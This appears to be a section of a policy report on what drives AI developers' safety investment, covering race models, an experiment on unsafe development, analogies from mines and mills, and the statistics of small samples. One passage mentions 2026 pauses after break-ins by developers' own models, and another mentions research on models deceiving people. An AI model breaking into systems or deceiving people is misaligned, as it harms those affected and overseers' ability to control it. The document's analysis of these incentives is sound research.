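A company's incentive to invest in safety depends partly on whom an accident would hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents involving a company's product and its buyers from those that hurt other people. Buyers can go elsewhere if a product is unsafe, so the market adds to the pressure from liability. Other people can't add that pressure because they aren't customers.

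AI developers face both kinds of accident, those that harm customers and those that harm other people. A model that deletes a customer's files is a bad product, and its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. The evidence on restaurant hygiene under private-equity ownership is relevant to that case. If someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. The nearest evidence for that case is on greenhouse gases, where private-equity owners did not clearly do better than listed companies.

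Trout also argues that AI companies will do too little safety research, because it has high upfront costs and competitors can use the results. He expects an "AI Three Mile Island" (after the American reactor accident of 1979) to damage the reputation of the whole industry. Each company would then have a reason to want the others to be careful, but would consider only its own lost sales when deciding how careful to be. Trout has an interest in the conclusion, because he works for a company that insures AI and he recommends compulsory insurance for the worst risks. He says his employer did not fund the article.

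### A model of the race

Speed is a bigger difference. A pulp mill that takes a year to install a filter can still sell pulp afterwards, but an AI developer that delays a model for a year may fall behind its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

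A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because a working AI of its own is worth 1 and a rival's is worth 1 − e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

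(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and there is a 50% chance of disaster. At that point, cutting safety by another 0.01 would add one percentage point to a team's chance of a prize worth 0.5, a gain of 0.005. It would also add 0.01 to the risk in the half of cases where the team wins anyway, a loss of 0.005. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

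Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if the teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
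| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance.

These percentages follow from strong assumptions and don't estimate real risk. In the model, the teams choose once, at the same time, and the highest score always wins. There are no customers, courts or regulators. Every precaution slows a team down, so the model leaves out safety work that also improves the product, and it ignores harm to people outside the race. Counting that harm would not make selfish teams more careful, but it would make the result much worse.

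### Replies to the model

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the best score always wins. They modelled two states racing for a military technology, with the chance of winning given by

chance that team 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how far a small lead decides the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and 98% if m is 20. Public knowledge of capabilities turned out to be more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was high. Otherwise it tended to help, because rivals who find out that they are far apart compete less. The warning about information in the original model therefore depends on how much luck there is in AI research, which nobody has measured.

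Another objection is that real companies can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that this can't happen in a model where everyone chooses once. In their model, two firms keep developing until they decide to stop. Each carries on whatever its rival does if the risk is low compared with the profits, but if the risk is high, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too. Whether both stop then depends on how quickly each can see that the other has stopped, and on whether each believes the other is rational. Faster detection can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because a firm that will soon find out what its rival has done is tempted to wait and stop second.

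*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that can slow down without stopping. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and a slower joint pace can each be self-sustaining, so the same companies facing the same hazard could end up doing either. This makes safety harder to predict from a company's features.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how racing between AI companies affects the risk of catastrophe. In its main example, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three kept to a common limit on research, this would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. If only one company kept to the limit, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the industry would get only part of the benefit. But Gan took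 the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The example therefore shows how much risk racing could add if those inputs were right, but it isn't evidence that companies race that hard.

People seem to respond to rivals in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but added to the risk of a setback at the end. Players chose unsafe development about as often when this risk could reach 90% as when it could reach only 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80% higher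 after seeing a rival do so in the previous round (calculated from the coefficient of 0.607).

The researchers looked for this second pattern only after their planned tests had failed, so the finding needs to be replicated. The evidence that players who fell behind took more risks is even weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

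A race raises c, the cost of a precaution in the decision rule, because a developer that takes the precaution may lose its lead. The increase depends on how close the competitors are. None of the studies of shops, mills or mines involved this kind of race. The closest case is probably the drug companies that tested more after an error and applied for fewer patents while they did so.

### Verdicts on each feature

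The table applies the three conditions to the main predictors.

| Feature | Does the mechanism operate? | Does the feature mean the same? | Are AI developers within the range? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes, through fixed costs | Only roughly | The smaller ones | Partly carries over |
| Ownership | Mostly not | No | No | Does not carry over |
| Finances | Yes for limited liability, unclear for debt | Only roughly | Few of them | Partly carries over |
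| Past incidents | Yes for small ones | Yes for small ones | Not for catastrophes | Partly carries over |
| Regulatory exposure | Yes for averting laws, less so for inspection | Mostly | The larger ones | Carries over |
| Internal management | Unclear | No | No | Unknown |

Fixed costs should matter to a developer with a few hundred staff, for which a team to test for biological misuse is a large expense. This may partly explain why the small developers in the AI Safety Index scored badly. Among companies that can easily afford such a team, size should predict little about how much they invest in safety, as Apple's score on the White House commitments suggests.

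The findings on ownership depend on features of mines and energy firms that AI companies lack. Private coal-mine owners probably knew the miners, and the cleaner private energy firms were often cooperatives owned by their customers. An unlisted AI developer may belong to its founders, venture funds and larger technology companies, and these owners are no closer to the potential victims than ordinary shareholders are. Public benefit corporations may well be more careful, but the studies of mines and power stations didn't cover them and so provide no evidence that they are.

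The finding on limited liability carries over almost unchanged, and applies even to the richest developers if the loss is large enough. The results on debt and cash are harder to use, because a lack of money can stop a factory from buying machine guards, while a developer with plenty of money may still be short of chips. In Gan's model, a company's computing power keeps growing but is always split between customers, research on stronger models and safety research, so even a rich company can give safety research a larger share only by giving at least one of the others a smaller one.

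The pauses of 2026 suggest that developers have reacted to break-ins by their own models and by a competitor's, so the evidence on past accidents seems to apply to incidents of that size. That evidence also suggests that their caution will fade. It applies less well to the worst accidents, because the coal industry had hundreds to learn from and no AI developer has had one. If an AI disaster were bad enough, developers might not get another chance to be more careful. They may not learn much from near misses either, since mine operators and organisations that launch rockets learned little from theirs.

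The link between regulatory exposure and joining voluntary programmes is the finding most likely to carry over. Coglianese and Nash found broad agreement, across several kinds of research, that firms join voluntary programmes partly to avoid regulation, and that those who join tend to be large, polluting and heavily regulated. The leading AI developers are the obvious counterpart to these firms. There are also few of them, which in theory makes it easier for them to act together against a proposed law, although studies of 33/50 did not find this effect. The promise of fewer inspections matters less, because AI developers have no equivalent of the inspectors who regularly visited 33/50 members' plants.

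This finding predicts who will sign a pledge better than what they will do afterwards. Coglianese and Nash conclude that programmes work best when a government can check members' claims, but Wang and colleagues note that the White House set up no way to monitor its commitments. The type of programme also matters. Coglianese and Nash focus on programmes that a government designs or negotiates, and treat those that companies write for themselves as a separate type. Frontier safety frameworks belong to the second type, and the best evidence on that type, from Responsible Care, is discouraging.

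The findings on internal management are too uncertain to apply to AI developers. The Memphis survey couldn't show whether risk managers caused organisations to take precautions, and a risk manager who organises earthquake drills has a very different job from a researcher who studies how models deceive people. The evidence from pulp mills suggests that senior managers' commitment matters, which is plausible for AI developers too, but nobody has measured that commitment in a way that would allow a comparison.

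### What 16 companies can show

It would be better to test these predictions on AI developers directly, but there are too few of them. A correlation between a feature and a safety score passes the usual 5% test only if it exceeds

t ÷ √(t² + n − 2)

where n is the number of companies and t is a threshold from statistical tables, 2.14 for 16 companies and 2.36 for nine. The correlation therefore has to exceed about 0.50 among the 16 White House signatories and about 0.67 among the nine developers in the AI Safety Index.

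Many real effects are smaller than that. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of 16 companies would detect it only about a third of the time, and a study of nine would detect it less than a fifth of the time. When the larger study did detect it, the estimate would be at least 0.5, which is too high by at least a quarter. A researcher would need about 47 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

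In the White House scores, for example, membership of the Frontier Model Forum has a correlation of 0.86 with a company's score, and signing in July 2023 has one of 0.73, so both pass. Being one of the six most valuable listed companies has a correlation of only 0.18, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.35 to 0.62, so being that large could still matter a good deal, in either direction.

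Passing the test doesn't show much either, because the features overlap and a feature can pass by chance. Forum membership and early signing have a correlation of 0.88 and differ only for Inflection, so only that company's data could separate their effects in a regression that included both. The estimate for each feature would be about twice as uncertain as if the two were unrelated. A researcher who tested six unrelated features with no effect would have a 26% chance of finding at least one that passed.

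Scoring individual models adds less information than the number of models suggests, because models from the same company resemble each other. If researchers tested five models from each of 16 companies, and results for two models from the same company had a correlation of 0.8, the 80 results would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones (80 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8)).

### Data for a proper test

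The most useful new evidence would be audited figures for how much money, staff and computing power each developer devotes to safety, using the same definition of safety work for all of them. The auditor would have to decide which work the company would have done anyway to improve its product. Figures for several years would let researchers see whether investment rose before or after a company joined a scheme, had an incident or faced a new law. A simpler proposal from Wang and colleagues would also help. They suggest a public report six months after a company makes a commitment, including whether the company did anything differently as a result.

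Researchers also need reports of incidents and near misses from many developers, including those well behind the leaders. The European Union's 2014 aviation rules are a model for this. They require organisations to report safety occurrences and authorities to exchange the information. Each AI developer's report would need to include a measure of use, such as the number of hours its agents had run, because otherwise the busiest developer would look like the most dangerous. Reporting would also have to be compulsory, because under a voluntary system the companies that looked hardest for problems would have the worst records.

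Legal cutoffs could help researchers separate cause from selection. If a law applied only to developers above a certain size, researchers could compare those just above the cutoff with those just below it, much as Johnson did with fines of around $40,000. This comparison works only if enough companies are near the cutoff, so researchers would learn more from a cutoff that covered dozens of mid-sized developers than from one that covered only the largest.
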